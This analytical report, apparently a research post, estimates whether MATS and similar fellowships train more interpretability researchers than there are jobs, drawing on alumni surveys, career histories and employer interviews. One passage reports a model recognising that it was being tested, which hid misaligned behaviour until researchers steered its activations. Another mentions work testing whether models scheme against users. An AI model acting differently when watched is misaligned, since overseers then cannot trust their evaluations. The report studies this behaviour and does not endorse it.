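The calculation simplifies the definition of oversupply in several ways. It treats every fellow who is looking for a job as qualified. If employers would seriously consider only two thirds of the 60, there would be 40 qualified fellows for 39 openings, and almost no surplus. The calculation also leaves out people still searching from previous years and qualified outsiders who apply and fail. Including either group would increase the surplus, as would counting only the openings junior enough for a fellow.

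### The inputs that decide the result

To see which inputs matter most, each one can be moved across its range while the others stay at their middle values. The result then changes from the starting point of about 20 fellows too many:

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained per year | 60 | 3 too few | 145 | 48 too many |
| Growth in positions | 21% | 34 too many | 60% | 1 too few |
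| Positions outside universities | 120 | 34 too many | 245 | 7 too many |
| Share of fellows looking | 50% | 11 too many | 75% | 36 too many |
| Share going to outside hires | 30% | 6 too many | 60% | 29 too many |
| Departures per year | 5% | 24 too many | 10% | 20 too many |

The departure rate has little effect on the surplus. The number of people trained and the growth in positions are the only inputs that can each remove it alone.

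The number trained is the easier of the two to measure, because MATS could publish the subject of each fellow's main project. It may also rise soon, because MATS is adding a third cohort each year. If all fellowships together trained 150 people, positions would have to grow by about 92% a year for everyone who looked for a job to find one, compared with about 59% at the current middle value of 100.

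Growth in positions is harder to establish, and its true range may be wider than 21% to 60%. If interpretability teams had doubled over the past year, the middle case would become a shortage of about 37 fellows. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing, and expected much more interpretability research. It quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic and thinks that checking models for hidden problems is becoming very hard and will need new techniques, such as ones from interpretability. But a lab can meet a need for more interpretability by moving its own staff onto it, which creates no openings for outsiders.

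If positions keep growing by 35% a year while 60 new fellows look for work each year, openings for fellows rise from 39 in the first year to 52 in the second and 71 in the third. By the third year there are enough openings for that year's fellows, and the people left over from the first two years find places during the fourth. If growth is 21% a year instead, new fellows outnumber openings through the fifth year, and the backlog reaches about 100 people before it starts to shrink.

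## Alumni surveys and career tracking: where former fellows work

On the middle estimate, about 60 interpretability fellows look for a job in their subject each year and about 20 of them don't get one. Surveys of former fellows show some unemployment, but their percentages cover AI safety fellows in general, including people who worked on policy or theory. None of them reports interpretability fellows separately, so it's unclear from the surveys whether those 20 end up out of work.

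So the surveys can't directly show whether interpretability fellows are out of work more often than others. They can still put bounds on the unemployment rate for fellows as a whole, and one survey covers a cohort in which about half the research was on interpretability.

### The 2024 survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment, which aims to give AI systems the right goals, or control, which aims to contain systems whose goals may be wrong. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities, which means making AI more powerful.

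The other 15 of the 72 were doing something else. MATS doesn't say how many of them were unemployed, but some clearly had jobs. One was a postdoctoral researcher in another subject who thought about alignment in their spare time.

The categories have unclear boundaries. MATS quotes one respondent's description as typical of alumni work but doesn't say which category it belongs to. That respondent was doing an interpretability project at AI Safety Camp and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. The capabilities figure also depends on very few responses. Three alumni chose that category, but two answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them would raise the share from 1.4% to about 4%. One of the three was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety.

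Since the fellowship, 54% of survey respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most about 25 people.

The other 33 respondents either had not applied for a job or had not got past the first round. The published figures don't separate these two groups, so a doctoral student who wasn't looking for work would be counted with someone who had been rejected many times. On another question, 39% of respondents said job recommendations would be useful, though people who already have a job may want those too.

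### What the missing answers could hide

If 72 people are 46% of the eligible alumni, there were about 157 in total, and 85 did not reply. The 78% of respondents who worked on alignment, independently or for an employer, come to 56 people. The share among all alumni must then lie between

56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36%, if none of the 85 worked on alignment, and

(56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90%, if all of them did.

The same calculation gives limits for the other answers:

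| Situation | Respondents | Lowest share of all alumni | Highest share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment or control work | 56 (78%) | 36% | 90% |
| Job or internship in alignment or control | 35 (49%) | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 (29%) | 13% | 68% |
| Capabilities or anything else | 16 (22%) | 10% | 64% |

It is very unlikely that all or none of the people who didn't reply work on alignment. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from MATS, but so do people with demanding jobs at labs. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share among all alumni would be 57%. If they were equally likely, it would be 78%. A figure between the two seems reasonable, though the survey gives no reason to favor either end.

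The bottom row of the table, which is the most relevant to unemployment, suggests that at least 10% of alumni were in neither alignment jobs nor independent research. Many of them may have had other jobs, so the survey is consistent with a lot of unemployment but provides no direct evidence of any.

### Five months after the extension

MATS counted unemployed alumni in a later, smaller survey. Fifty fellows applied to the spring 2024 extension, and MATS accepted 36, who continued their research from April to July. About five months later, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were unemployed.

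MATS's figures for what each person was doing contain an inconsistency. Its summary puts 6% at technical safety organisations, which is one person, but the main text says that about 17%, or three people, had found work at established organisations. With the second figure, the groups add up to 18:

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| Doctoral study | 4 |
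| Job at an established organisation | 3 |
| Unemployed | 3 |
| Co-founded an organisation | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |

Both figures could be right if two of the three joined organisations that don't specialise in technical safety.

This group of 18 is the closest available substitute for a survey of interpretability fellows. It came mostly from the winter 2023-24 cohort, in which interpretability made up 44% to 52% of the research, depending on the measure. At those shares, eight or nine of the 18 would be interpretability fellows, but MATS doesn't say whether any of the three unemployed people were interpretability fellows. One member of the group co-founded Decode Research, which works on interpretability.

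The follow-up covers only 18 of the 36 extension fellows, so each person changes the unemployment rate by more than five percentage points. Even if the 18 were a random sample of a much larger group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 41%. Depending on how many of the missing 18 had jobs, unemployment among all 36 could have been anywhere from 8% to 58%.

Extension fellows also differ from other fellows. People who got a job straight after the main programme did not need an extension, so the group may have contained more people who would struggle to find work. But MATS required extension applicants to have their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, which would have excluded some of the weakest candidates.

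### Why the unemployed fellows had no job

MATS treats the three cases as a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It attributes such failures partly to a gap between the number of safety positions and the number of interested researchers, which is consistent with a surplus of researchers. It also mentions a lack of backup plans, difficulty moving from supervised research to industry, and insufficient technical skill or research experience.

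Fellows had raised many of these problems before they left. In a survey of 16 people near the end of the extension, at least 60% worried about meeting the experience requirements for technical jobs, such as three to five years of software or machine learning engineering at the top labs. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas and location. Someone who can't get an American visa may be unemployed even while teams in San Francisco can't fill their vacancies.

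Most of the extension fellows hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person joined a lab in a technical job unrelated to safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed.

Their mentors had been more hopeful. MATS reports that mentors assessed 56 fellows from the winter 2023-24 cohort and thought 41% of them, about 23 people, could receive a job offer from a lab's safety team. If the mentors were right, there were more capable fellows than lab positions. However, mentors may overrate people they chose and trained, and the best candidates could have been hired without doing the extension. Five months is also a short time to find a research job.

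Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, offers a different explanation in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says there will always be jobs in AI safety for the best people, but that many others do "some moderate re-skilling" and then can't get hired. If he is right, many of the people without jobs are not yet qualified, and the definition of oversupply would exclude them. His remark is about newcomers to AI safety in general, and it fits extension fellows less well because their mentors had endorsed them and MATS had judged their research plans good enough.

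### Independent research as a choice or a last resort

These results depend heavily on whether independent researchers count as having found work. Excluding the four doctoral students, the extension follow-up includes 14 people, three of whom (21%) were unemployed. If all six independent researchers would have preferred a job, nine of the 14 (64%) had failed to find the work they wanted.

Some people choose to work independently, including one respondent to the 2024 survey who had about ten project ideas and planned to start with the quickest. Extension fellows usually needed a grant, so a funder had judged their research worth paying for. Almost all said they joined because they were excited to continue a project that was only beginning to produce results.

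Other evidence suggests that many would have taken a job. Near the end of the extension, about 43% of respondents named an existing safety organisation as their first choice, and about 56% named one as their second. In the later follow-up, only three of 18 people were at an established organisation of any kind, while six were independent. The two surveys didn't reach exactly the same people, but the difference is hard to explain if most of the six had wanted to work alone. MATS also says that several people were continuing independent research while looking for permanent positions.

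One alum who replied to the 2024 survey called the work "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Another had spent years applying for AI safety positions that fitted their constraints, and had found short-term grants too stressful.

Independent researchers who are applying for jobs count toward the surplus even if they have grants, but the figure of about 20 fellows a year leaves out everyone still searching from earlier years. MATS has trained 150 to 235 people in interpretability. If 29% of them are independent, as in the 2024 survey, that makes 44 to 68 people. If half of those want a job, roughly 22 to 34 are still searching, about as many as one year's surplus.

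This estimate is probably more useful as a rough guide to the size of the omission than as an exact number. The 29% comes from fellows in all subjects who finished by summer 2023, the one half is a guess, and the total includes recent fellows who are still in the extension phase.

### Second fellowships

A fellow who can't find a job might do another fellowship instead. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* analyses 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and PIBBSS. Clay found that 72 participants (11.1%) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, which Clay classes as mainly governance.

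Clay thought repeat fellowships were inefficient, since none of the nine programmes is designed to be much more senior than the others. A simpler explanation, which fits the difference between MATS and ERA, may be that fellows are moving up to more prestigious programmes. Clay describes MATS as one of the most prestigious, so ERA fellows may have more programmes to move up to than MATS fellows do. On that reading, most ERA fellows who do a second fellowship are advancing, and the lower MATS figure is a better guide to how many people are stuck.

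Repeat fellowships are no more common in the programmes that include interpretability. At MATS, Pivotal and PIBBSS together, 28 of 316 people (9%) did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 41 of 276 (15%) at the four programmes that Clay groups on the governance side (GovAI, ERA, IAPS and Talos). This is only weak evidence against the idea that interpretability fellows are unusually likely to need a second fellowship, because most people in both groups worked on other subjects and ERA accounts for much of the difference.

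A commenter on Clay's post reported that an average of 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before, and compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate. That is the top of the 5% to 10% range deducted earlier for repeat interpretability fellows. Another commenter wondered how many people return mainly for the money. The end-of-extension survey suggests that some return because they have nothing better, since a few fellows were considering whether another round of MATS was their best realistic option.

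Without such programmes, Kidd writes, people would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. Compared with that, a second fellowship may be a sensible choice even for someone who would rather have a job. But it delays the job search by several months, and surveys taken in the meantime will not show the problem. In its extension follow-up, MATS defined employment as any paid position, including a place on a programme that provides an income, so a person on a third fellowship would count as employed.

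MATS's six-month extension has the same effect on a much larger scale. MATS says 75 of its 98 summer 2025 fellows continued into it. A survey that autumn would have found hardly any unemployment among them, whatever the state of the job market.

Clay's figure of 11.1% is probably too low. The profiles include people who were still on their first fellowship and had not had time to do another. The profiles also come from LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list a less prestigious programme.

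Clay also found that around 80% of the alumni whose profiles he reviewed were working in AI safety, but he calls this result directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and decided for himself what counted as AI safety work. By his estimate, the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. If they cover half, the true share could be from 40% to 90%, and if they cover a third, from 27% to 93%. People who have left AI safety may have removed the fellowship from their profiles or never listed it, so the true share is more likely below 80% than above it.

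### MATS's newer figures

MATS has given the same percentage in its publicity since 2025. In its call for applicants to the winter 2025-26 cohort, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 of them were at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

About 310 people had graduated by then, counting the 157 from the 2024 survey and the next two cohorts of 63 and about 90. 80% would be roughly 250 people, leaving about 60 who were doing something else or untraced. Even if all 60 were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be no more than 20%. But this limit depends on how MATS found out what people were doing, which it doesn't explain. MATS also doesn't say whether the 250 include independent researchers.

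Later versions of the claim apply the percentage to more people. For summer 2026, MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and gave a total of 446 fellows. By mid-2026, its home page listed more than 527 researchers and the same 80%, no longer limited to earlier graduates. Recent fellows have had less time to find a job, and many go into the extension, so it would be a coincidence if the share had stayed exactly the same. MATS may have kept the old percentage when it updated the total.

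The home page shows that some interpretability fellows have found good jobs. Joseph Bloom, whom Neel Nanda mentored in winter 2023-24, now leads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute whose work includes interpretability. But the page features alumni to attract applicants, so it can't be used to estimate how common such careers are.

### The unreliable survey of 2025

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. MATS breaks down 106 of the responses by cohort. The cohorts add up to 101 people (95%) who worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) who worked at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people were in both categories.

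A member of a lab's safety team might reasonably count as both working at a lab and working on safety. But the figures for the summer 2025 cohort are not believable. They list 31 of its 33 respondents as working at a frontier lab, including all 18 listed under the extension. At the time of the survey, these people were still on the programme or had barely finished it.

The written summary gives a lower figure for safety organisations, "50–80%+" across cohorts, than the breakdown does. According to the summary, respondents also credited MATS with improving their skills less often than with giving them connections or a stronger CV, but in the data skills were the most common answer, with 32 mentions. A coding error that turned some negative answers into positive ones may have caused the employment figures.

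The analysis is unsigned and is one of 31, dated 10 May 2026, on a website separate from MATS's own. Someone at MATS or working for it probably produced the set, because it uses application records and mentor evaluations that outsiders would not normally have. According to the technical notes, one data problem was "saved to project memory", which suggests that an AI coding tool did some of the work. MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and that readers should treat its results as an upper limit.

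Correcting the error would still not show how many fellows are unemployed, because the breakdown doesn't include a figure for people without work. The three people in December 2024 are still the most recent unemployed fellows in any of these surveys. The numbers of positions and fellows have both grown since then, so the unemployment rate today could be higher or lower.

### How large a survey would need to be

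A survey that recorded each fellow's subject could test the claim directly, but it would need many respondents. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two unemployment rates. If 10% of other fellows and 20% of interpretability fellows were unemployed, the survey would need about 200 people from each group. Detecting a difference between 10% and 30% would take about 60.

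A survey of the people MATS has trained in interpretability would get about 70 to 110 responses if 46% replied, as in 2024. That would be enough to detect a tripling of the unemployment rate, but probably not a doubling. MATS would also need to look up the public profiles of people who didn't reply, and leave out anyone still in the extension. The survey should ask independent researchers and repeat fellows whether they had applied for a job, because otherwise it would count some people who had failed to find one as successes.

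## Career histories: who left interpretability, and why

Employment surveys can miss people who had to leave interpretability, because a fellow who wanted to stay in the field but became a software engineer counts as employed. Career histories can show that the person changed field, and sometimes why.

People leave interpretability mainly because they can't find a job in it, they lose confidence in the research, or another role looks more useful or pays better. Leaving is a forced pivot only in the first case.

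| Reason for leaving | Evidence that would identify it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No job was available | Unsuccessful applications for interpretability positions, and a statement that the person would have taken an offer | The person may have applied only to two or three famous labs |
| Lost confidence in the research | Doubts that the person wrote down before applying for jobs, or while working in interpretability | Rejection can make people doubt a field they used to like |
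| Another role looked more useful or better paid | An interpretability job or offer that the person gave up for the other role | People may describe the only job they could get as the more useful one |

The reasons for leaving interpretability can overlap. If a lab loses confidence in a technique and stops hiring for it, an applicant who specialised in it may have to leave the field.

Better pay is more likely to draw people away from grants and fellowships than from labs. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, plus catered meals and help with housing. That comes to $65,000 over a full year, while the salary in Anthropic's advert for an interpretability research scientist starts at $350,000. Someone who leaves independent research for an ordinary machine learning job may be leaving for the pay, but might have preferred an interpretability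 job at a lab if one had been available.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has explained its change of direction in unusual detail. The team is a useful comparison because its members had jobs throughout, so their doubts about the research can't have come from failing to find work.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These small networks learn to rebuild a model's internal activity from a long list of components, using only a few at a time. Researchers hoped that each component would correspond to one concept a person could recognise. Nanda told Wiblin that the autoencoders for a single family of models, Gemma 2, took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing power as training GPT-3.

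In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on the team, published a test of whether the technique was useful in practice. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained classifiers on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, including new jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safety training). They expected the autoencoders to have an advantage on these prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few readable concepts should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

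Instead, an ordinary linear probe, which doesn't use an autoencoder, was almost perfect even on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder component couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 components it could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The researchers had used them to find accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in a bracket, and had then removed those differences. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect them instead of harmfulness.

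Smith and colleagues didn't think their result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups were reporting similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at tasks where autoencoders had first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early successes kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a good alternative. This discouraged them because they had wanted autoencoders to outperform the alternatives, which makes them more believable when they say that the evidence changed their minds.

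The team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had somewhat over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool for exploring failures that nobody yet understands, because it thought they still worked well for that.

A broader change followed. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, looks for a measurable version of that problem in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. It gave several reasons:

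- Models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as noticing that they are being tested.
- Ambitious reverse engineering had made less progress than the team had hoped, both in its own work and elsewhere.
- Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments.

Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, which measured a rate of 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test and on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The rate rose to about 8%. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda stressed that this did not rely on near-complete understanding of the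 model. One pair of prompts was enough, and autoencoders did no better.

One reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that there was still plenty of room for ambitious interpretability, because AI systems might eventually compress decades of research into a short period. Fellows who still believe in reverse engineering therefore have some support, though Nanda's team is less likely to hire them.

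### What Nanda means by oversubscribed

Nanda began to grow more pessimistic about ambitious mechanistic interpretability in mid-2024, well before the announcement, according to his MATS mentor profile. By July 2025 he thought its most ambitious version was probably dead. In Wiblin's summary, he had gone from seeing a low chance of an enormous benefit to a high chance of a moderate one. He didn't think the expected value of going into the field had fallen much.

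In the same interview, Nanda said that interpretability was probably oversubscribed compared with other areas of AI safety. He attributed this to its better teaching material and its unusual appeal as an intellectual puzzle. He advised anyone without a strong preference to choose a more neglected subject. But he thought that people in AI safety exaggerate how easily researchers can switch fields, and said that he would be much less effective in another one.

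When Nanda called interpretability oversubscribed, he was talking about how AI safety should divide its researchers among subjects, which is different from an oversupply in the job market. By his standard, interpretability could have too many researchers even if all of them had jobs and employers were still looking for more, or too few even if hundreds of applicants were out of work because nobody would pay for the positions. His remark is good evidence that an experienced mentor would steer some newcomers elsewhere, but weak evidence of how many newcomers can't find work.

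### What the change meant for job seekers

The DeepMind team's members changed projects and kept their jobs, but an applicant can't switch so easily. Someone who spent a 2024 fellowship improving autoencoders and applied to DeepMind after March 2025 was offering expertise that the team had just decided it needed less. If no other employer wanted that expertise, the team's voluntary change of direction could have forced the applicant to change direction too. There is no public count of such cases.

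Demand for interpretability researchers seems to have shifted more than it shrank. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* lists the negative results on autoencoders alongside a post in which the DeepMind team was hiring for applied interpretability. Labs also disagreed. A month after DeepMind's researchers stepped back from autoencoders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for more work on mechanistic interpretability, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

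The DeepMind team argues that other interpretability researchers can follow it into the new work. The skills it expects many of them to have include manipulating a model's internal activity, investigating odd behaviour in depth, and designing experiments that could prove a hypothesis wrong. The team is probably right about its own staff, who had years of practice and an employer willing to let them retrain on the job, but a former fellow would first have to persuade a hiring manager that these skills carry over.

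The change could also reduce interpretability staffing without anyone losing a job. If DeepMind has 8 to 20 interpretability staff and half their work no longer involves a model's internals, interpretability loses the equivalent of 4 to 10 full-time staff.

### A researcher who lost confidence

Daniel Tan left mechanistic interpretability after losing confidence in it. In 2024 he joined the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, where he and a partner tried to improve a method for tracing how a model's components work together, with mediocre results. He later searched a small model for the components that make it refuse requests, and found little of interest. After six months he concluded that the inside of a model is too messy for the field's existing theories. He explained his decision in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, which his website dates to 30 December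 2024.

Tan seems to have left interpretability by choice. He mentions no failed application for an interpretability job, and he already had a place for January in the MATS stream of Owain Evans, whose research he admired. He found the timing frustrating because he thought interpretability was about to become interesting and that startups such as Goodfire might turn its techniques into products.

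Tan also had reasons besides the evidence. He thought his biggest problem was motivation, since he didn't enjoy working on basic methods, and he mentioned a lack of good mentors and collaborators. He might have stayed if he'd had more of them, so a shortage of senior researchers may push some people out of interpretability before they apply for a job in it.

Tan moved from interpretability to another part of AI safety, if interpretability means studying a network's internal computations. He called his new approach "prosaic interpretability", but commenters pointed out that the studies he admired mostly examine what models do and pay little attention to their internals. He agreed that "model internals" had been the wrong description.

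He also wouldn't appear in a count of interpretability-trained people who left, because his time with Nanda was in the training phase and his main fellowship project came later, in a different subject. People like him, who try interpretability for a few months and decide against it, may be the largest group of people who leave.

### Where interpretability fellows went

Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open Due Aug 29* (2025) that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years, and that seven of them were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. If the 50 included the eight fellows who were on the MATS programme that summer, seven of the remaining 42 (17%) had reached a lab.

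The other 35 may still have been working on interpretability at startups, nonprofits or universities, or independently. Nanda's figure is therefore a minimum for the number who stayed and doesn't provide an estimate of how many left. His mentees are also probably more employable than most interpretability fellows because his stream is so selective.

MATS's home page allows a much smaller sample with names. It quotes 13 alumni on what the fellowship did for them and lists what they have done since. The sample includes each of the 13 whose profile links their fellowship to their own research on a model's internals. Someone whose profile mentions interpretability only as a current subject doesn't qualify, because choosing people for what they do now would guarantee that they had stayed. Three people meet the rule:

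- Joseph Bloom, now at the UK's AI Security Institute, stayed.
- Marius Hobbhahn, who published research on mechanistic interpretability, moved within AI safety. He runs Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their users, and says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.
- Nina Panickssery, who wrote a paper on steering a language model by changing its internal activity, became a research scientist at Anthropic. Her profile mentions mentoring on alignment projects, but not whether her own work is still on interpretability.

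Of these three alumni, one stayed in interpretability, one moved within AI safety, one is hard to classify, and none clearly left AI safety. This is very weak evidence that few people leave. MATS's latest figure implies that a quarter of its alumni in all subjects have left. If the same share of interpretability fellows had left, three chosen at random would include no leavers 42% of the time. These three were also not a random sample, because MATS chose them for its publicity.

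The same page shows that people also move into interpretability. Jesse Hoogland was in a stream on deceptive AI when he became interested in how models develop during training. He now runs Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies this under the name developmental interpretability. Counting only those who leave would exaggerate the field's loss of researchers. But newcomers from other subjects add to the competition for fellows looking for work, unless they start organisations that hire.

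A better sample would include everyone in a few past interpretability streams, whether or not they had done well. Turner and Cloud, who mentor another MATS stream, publish a numbered list of the roles their former mentees have taken. Similar lists from every interpretability mentor would show how many people changed fields. The mentees would still have to explain why, because a mentor may not know which jobs a mentee failed to get. Even a complete list for Nanda's 42 fellows would leave a wide margin of error. If 30% had left, the 95% confidence interval for similar interpretability fellows would run from about 16% to 44%.

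No one in these histories is confirmed to have been forced to leave interpretability. The closest case is a fellow in the follow-up to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* who took a technical job unrelated to safety at a frontier lab. But MATS doesn't say what the fellow researched or why they took the job.

### Accounts of failed job searches

A former cybersecurity worker who couldn't find a permanent job in AI safety wrote about the experience. The writer left a job in autumn 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and interest in the field surged, and used a grant to spend a year learning alignment research. Afterwards, the writer did occasional temporary work for an underfunded organisation and sometimes reached the final interview at large labs. Rejection emails usually mentioned 400 to 700 applications for each position.

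A candidate who keeps reaching the last round can't tell whether the next application will succeed or whether it is time to stop, and employment figures don't capture this uncertainty. The writer of this account feared poverty and permanent unemployment, and worried that AI would soon take over the jobs they had left behind. Someone in that position may spend years looking for work before leaving the field.

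An applicant's odds of finding work are better than the number of applications per job suggests. The writer took 400 applications for one job to mean a 0.25% chance at best, but the same people apply for many jobs. If the same 500 people apply for 20 positions, and each position goes to a different person, each position has an acceptance rate of 0.2%, but 4% of the applicants find work. Strong candidates also have much better odds than weak ones, and the writer's interviews at labs suggest above-average chances.

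This account concerns alignment in general, and the writer doesn't describe any training in interpretability. Even several accounts like it wouldn't show how common failed job searches are, because people who have had one may be more likely to write about it, or may keep quiet to avoid putting off employers.

Researchers also mostly change their minds without saying so publicly. One reader thanked Nanda for explaining the DeepMind team's decision in public and remarked that most people pivot quietly. Researchers who do publish their reasons probably have an argument to make about the field, so public histories will tend to overrepresent people who lost confidence in it relative to those who ran out of money.

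Advice to job seekers makes career histories even harder to interpret. Some people who replied to the cybersecurity worker suggested security work that would help AI safety. Another person thought most junior people with technical skills should take an ordinary AI job for now, because safety was too crowded. A rejected applicant who followed that advice would have the same public profile as someone who had always preferred industry.

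### Interpretability as preparation for other jobs

Some people may never have intended to stay in interpretability. In an online exchange, one AI safety commentator argued that it prepares people for ordinary machine learning engineering better than other alignment research does, and that a noticeable share of young researchers choose it partly because it will help them get a well-paid job elsewhere. The commentator also suspected that labs like to support junior interpretability researchers because the labs know how to judge their work, and because some of them will later move to making AI more capable.

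The respondent partly agreed, and thought it plausible that individuals learn interpretability to build their skills and later move into something else. But the respondent considered this very different from labs funding the research to train commercial engineers, and doubted that Google DeepMind hires interpretability researchers or supports Nanda's mentoring for that purpose. The respondent found that motive more plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Someone else asked whether the explanation might instead be that people who already like machine learning engineering are drawn to interpretability.

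Tan's experience counts against the claim that interpretability is good preparation. He wrote that it had taught him little about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing code for large-scale experiments. He had gained the habit of working fast and not fooling himself, which matches the DeepMind team's list of transferable skills better than an engineering job advert. But he is one person who spent about six months in the field, and a fellow who had built research tools for large models could have learned much more engineering.

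One recent graduate with programming experience hesitated to commit to interpretability, worrying that such a specialised research subject would make it harder to get technical jobs later.

MATS reports that mentors in its winter 2023-24 cohort rated the typical scholar's commitment to reducing AI risk at 8 out of 10, and gave 85% of scholars at least 6. These ratings cover scholars in all subjects, not only interpretability. A 5 meant that a scholar was partly motivated by AI risk but might switch to something else if the work required too much personal sacrifice. However, a scholar who sincerely wants to reduce risk could still choose the subject that offers the best fallback.

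Hardly any respondents to the 2024 alumni survey worked on capabilities, so few people seem to have used the fellowship as a route to that work. The survey had no question about what they would have done if they hadn't found a job in safety. A fallback affects the job market even if few people use it, because it makes a fellowship in a crowded subject less risky. If interpretability offers a better fallback than other subjects, people will keep applying to study it after openings become scarce, and the number of trained researchers will be slow to fall.

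## Interviews with employers: what hiring managers asked for

AI safety employers regularly complain that they can't find the people they need, which would be surprising if interpretability had many more good candidates than jobs. MATS interviewed employers about this in early 2024 and again in the last quarter of 2025. Neither study separates interpretability employers from the rest, so the findings apply to AI safety in general except where they come from an interpretability team.

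### Who took part

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours. It published what it saw as the consensus, without attributing views to any person or organisation. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd later described the interviewees as leaders or hiring managers at all the major AI safety labs of the time. But MATS's report also lists funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts, so probably not all of the interviewees were employers.

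Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had looked for the most senior safety person at every hiring organisation it could find. This is a sensible way to learn what employers want, but it leaves out organisations that had stopped hiring, which makes the job market look better than it was.

For the second study, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS again chose the organisations, this time from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Teichman calls the result a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. He doesn't report how many of the 23 mentioned each need, so readers can't tell whether nearly everyone raised it or a few people stressed it forcefully.

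MATS and the employers also had some reason to see a shortage, since MATS raises money to train researchers and employers benefit from a larger choice of applicants. Neither study interviewed the people these employers had rejected.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS sorted researchers into three types based on its 2024 interviews. One type, Connectors, link theoretical arguments about AI risk to experiments, and often start new research directions or organisations. MATS's examples include Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. Most Connectors can run experiments, but they choose them based on a theory about how AI could go wrong. They usually take a long time to become productive because they first have to absorb and argue about many competing theories.

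Iterators run an experiment, learn from the result and quickly decide what to try next. Some eventually lead teams, but even inexperienced ones can be useful to a team with many experiments to run. MATS's examples include Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, who are both best known for interpretability. Nanda's advice to make a new plot every few minutes describes well how an Iterator works. Most interpretability fellowships probably train people for this role.

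Amplifiers make other people more productive, usually by managing them, running projects or explaining research to outsiders. Kidd compares them to technical program managers at software companies, who may write little code but must understand the engineers' work. Amplifiers know more about the research than ordinary operations staff but do less of it than researchers. Some are former researchers who burned out, and Kidd counts himself among them.

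MATS warns that few people fit neatly into one type, especially once they have experience. The preferences it found in 2024 depended on the kind of employer:

| Employer | Most wanted in 2024 | Next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab safety teams | Iterators | Amplifiers | A large backlog of experiments |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 FTE | Iterators | Machine learning engineers | The founder already supplies the ideas |
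| Organisations with 10 to 30 FTE | Amplifiers | Iterators | More staff than the founders can manage |
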